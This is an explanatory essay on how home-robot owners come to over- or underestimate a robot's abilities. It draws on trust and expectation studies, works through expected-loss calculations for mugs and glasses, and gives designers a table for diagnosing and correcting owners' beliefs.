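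Real users may be even quicker to stop. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) describe earlier experiments in which one mistake greatly reduced people's trust in a robot. In a new test, 319 people took part in a simulated office evacuation, and the robot tried to regain their trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving them reasons to trust it. Each method could work when the robot next asked for their trust, but none worked immediately after the mistake. The home robot should therefore save its explanation for the next time Dina opens the menu to move a mug.

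This seems to contradict the betting study, in which people readily forgave a failed robot after watching it succeed twice. But the researchers chose what those people saw next. At home, Dina decides whether the robot tries again, and if she doesn't ask it to, she never sees the successes that would have changed her mind.

In the virtual evacuation, 25% of participants ignored the leading robot and 73% ignored the pointing ones, even when the robots had made no mistake and there was no crowd. Wagner also cites an experiment by another group in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The people who ignored the robots didn't necessarily underestimate them, because many people prefer an exit they already know. Similarly, 14 of 20 Baxter users set out to teach a new action when they could have widened an old one. They may have doubted that the old action would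 work, or they may never have thought of using it.

Close supervision can also keep an owner's estimate of the robot's ability too low. Suppose an owner takes the mug out of the robot's hand in half of all attempts, chosen more or less at random, and remembers each one as a time the robot needed help. The robot succeeds in 90% of the remaining attempts, so by the owner's count it manages only 45% of mugs without help. The robot's movements may prompt the owner to step in. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's hesitation can mean caution, giving way, a change of plan or a failure. An owner who can't tell which has good reason to take the mug.

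Committing to watch a few attempts before she decides anything would help Dina with both problems. If she watches the robot move five plastic mugs first, the chance that she ever gives up on mugs falls from 11% to about 1%.

### What matters more, expectations or performance?

*Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot* (Horstmann and Krämer, 2020) compared the influence of expectations with that of a robot's actual skill. The analysis covered 162 people, nearly all students, who played a guessing game with the small humanoid Nao and then swapped personal details with it. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot, which conversed fairly naturally in the skilled version but in the unskilled one misunderstood people several times, made grammatical errors and sometimes accepted only "yes" or "no". Beforehand, half the participants had read that Nao would become a helpful assistant,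 and the other half that it would compete with humans and take over many of their tasks.

| Average rating (out of 5) | Skilled | Unskilled | Assistant | Competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.03 | 3.38 | 3.78 | 3.63 |
| The interaction | 4.23 | 3.61 | 4.08 | 3.77 |

Skill had a larger effect than the robot's expected role on how sociable and how competent people found the robot. Expected role affected the sociability ratings but had no significant effect on the competence ratings. People's earlier experience with robots and their fears about them had no significant effect on either rating, though the study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect.

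Horstmann and Krämer conclude that a robot's behaviour matters more than people's expectations. That holds for the expectation they varied, about the robot's future role. But everyone had read that Nao's interaction skills were highly developed, so those who met the unskilled version had been led to expect too much. They may have given low ratings because they were disappointed, or because they disliked talking to a robot that didn't understand them. To separate these explanations, researchers would also have to tell some people in advance that the robot understands little. In the small study of Pleo and AIBO, which did vary what people expected the robots to be able to do, people with lower expectations gave higher ratings.

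*From Failing to Exceeding User Expectations* (Hu, Crisp and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale study of how the size and direction of the expectation gap relate to people's intention to adopt a robot. Direction has to be considered separately from performance, because a robot that handles 60% of glasses exceeds the expectations of someone who expected 30%, while one that handles 90% disappoints someone who expected 99%. If exceeding expectations made people want a robot, a maker could gain buyers by understating what a mediocre one can do.

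Wanting to buy a robot also doesn't reliably predict whether someone will use it well. The person most eager to buy the home robot may wrongly believe that it never drops a glass. Designers need to know which tasks people give the robot after buying it, and whether it can do them.

### One owner, two errors

Chloe expects the home robot to succeed with 60% of mugs and 90% of glasses, but the true rates are 90% and 60%. Her errors average out to zero, yet both lead her to the wrong choice. Let $c$ be the effort of putting one item away by hand, and suppose that breaking a mug or glass would be four times as bad. She should then use the robot for anything it handles more than 75% of the time, which means giving it the mugs and putting the glasses away herself. She does the opposite. Putting a mug away herself takes effort $c$, while the expected loss from using the robot would have been $0.1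 \times 4c = 0.4c$. Giving the robot a glass has an expected loss of $0.4 \times 4c = 1.6c$, while doing it herself would have taken effort $c$. Each mistake leaves her $0.6c$ worse off per item.

The same person can expect too much of one robot action and too little of another, because people learn about actions separately. Chloe may have stopped using the robot for mugs after seeing it drop one on the first day, but she may also expect it to polish her wine glasses because she watched a video of it polishing one.

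The two errors cost the same here only because the mug and the tumbler matter equally to her. If breaking an object costs $L$, the expected losses per item are

$$\text{needless work: } c - (1-p)L \qquad\qquad \text{misplaced reliance: } (1-p)L - c$$

The loss from expecting too little of a robot can't exceed $c$, the effort of doing the job by hand, but the loss from expecting too much has no such limit. If breaking a vase would be 50 times as bad for Chloe as the effort of moving it herself, and the robot succeeds 60% of the time, her expected net loss from giving it the job is $0.4 \times 50c - c = 19c$. Misplaced reliance may also harm other people, as it did Herzberg.

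Small losses add up. Putting away two mugs a day that the robot should have handled costs Chloe about $438c$ over a year, far more than the vase. But she will complain about the vase and probably never mention the mugs, because she doesn't know the robot could have put them away. A maker who relies on complaints will therefore tend to make the robot more cautious and its warnings stronger, which may lead users to underestimate it even more without the maker noticing.

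For some people, underestimating the robot is worse than overestimating it, even on a single occasion. The calculation assumes that the owner can easily do the job by hand, but a person with a severe motor impairment who uses a wheelchair-mounted arm may have to wait for a carer to bring a drink. The effort $c$ is then very large, and a user who never tries an action that works depends on someone else every day.

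Correcting one error can also encourage the other. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures so that people will follow them. That saves time when the robot leads them the right way, but it would also make people more likely to follow it to a blocked exit. He also insists that developers show such a robot does no harm before anyone deploys it, and his advice about authority is safe only under that condition.

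### Working back from what users do

Before deciding that a user's belief is wrong, a designer should check it. An owner who keeps rescuing mugs from the robot may have a kitchen where most mugs stand against a wall. If the robot succeeds much less often in a test in that kitchen than it did in the laboratory, the robot or its stated conditions need correcting, and the owner's beliefs may be fine.

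If the robot performs as expected, the owner's behaviour suggests where to look:

| What the owner does | Likely belief | Check | Change if confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asks for something impossible | "It can do this if I find the right words" | Ask what they would try next | State the limit and offer the nearest possible action |
| Leaves the room while the robot handles glasses | "It won't drop one", or "it will stop in time" | Ask how many of 50 glasses would be safe, and what happens if one slips | Have the robot leave glasses for the owner by default |
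| Constantly stops the robot or takes over | "It's about to drop that" | Replay the moment before they stepped in and ask what they expected | Show completed attempts, or make the movement clearer |
| Never uses an action that would help | "It won't work", or no belief at all | Ask them to list what the robot can do, then show the menu | Offer a harmless trial, or suggest the action when it is useful |

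Repeated requests are the easiest of these to find, because the robot's software can log them. The wording often shows what the owner thinks is wrong. Someone who types "cut the apple", "slice the apple" and "chop the fruit" within two minutes probably thinks the robot has misunderstood. Someone who types the same sentence every morning may think the robot is still learning, or that an update will add the ability. The first person needs to be told, "This robot can't cut food, and rewording the request won't help." The second also needs to know whether the maker plans to add cutting. If the robot can do the action but something is blocking it, such as a full hand, the message should explain how to unblock it, because the owner is right to keep asking.

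An owner who leaves the robot to work alone may have good reasons. The glasses may be plastic, or the owner may accept an occasional breakage in exchange for free time, so the check includes a question about what happens if a glass slips. If the owner expects three of 50 glasses to break and finds that acceptable, the designer should correct the number and let them decide again. The default should change only if they then decide against taking the risk. Reminding them that the robot failed last week may not be enough, since people followed the robot in the staged fire minutes after watching it get lost, so the current figures should appear when the owner selects a glass.

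A designer can judge whether an owner intervenes too much by comparing the number of interventions with the number of expected failures. If the home robot should fail about five times in 50 attempts with mugs, but the owner stepped in 25 times, most of those interventions were probably unnecessary. The owner's comments on the replay then help distinguish two reasons for stepping in. An owner who says "it was going to drop it" has misjudged the robot's grip, and seeing completed attempts can help correct that. An owner who says "I didn't know what it was doing" may have an accurate idea of the success rate. That person needs a smoother movement or an on-screen message such as "turning the mug to fit the shelf", rather than more examples of success.

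Unused actions are the hardest to interpret. If the owner leaves "load the dishwasher" off their list but recognises it on the menu and expects it to work, they had forgotten it, and a suggestion after dinner may be enough. If they expect it to fail, they need to see it succeed with something unbreakable. They may also know that it works but not want it. In the student replication, people who had seen the robot make no mistakes still rated their likelihood of using it in a kitchen at an average of only 1 to 1.33 out of 5. They complained that it was slow, and reassurance about its reliability would not have helped with that.

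The designer should make these checks for each action separately, since Chloe would appear in two rows of the table on the same evening. The designer should also watch people as well as question them, because Wagner notes that evacuees' recorded movements often conflicted with their own accounts of what they did. After making a change, the designer can repeat the question about 50 attempts and look at the logs again a few weeks later. If Chloe now says that the robot would handle 45 of 50 mugs but still puts every mug away herself, doubt about its reliability is no longer the reason, and the designer should find out how long the robot takes.
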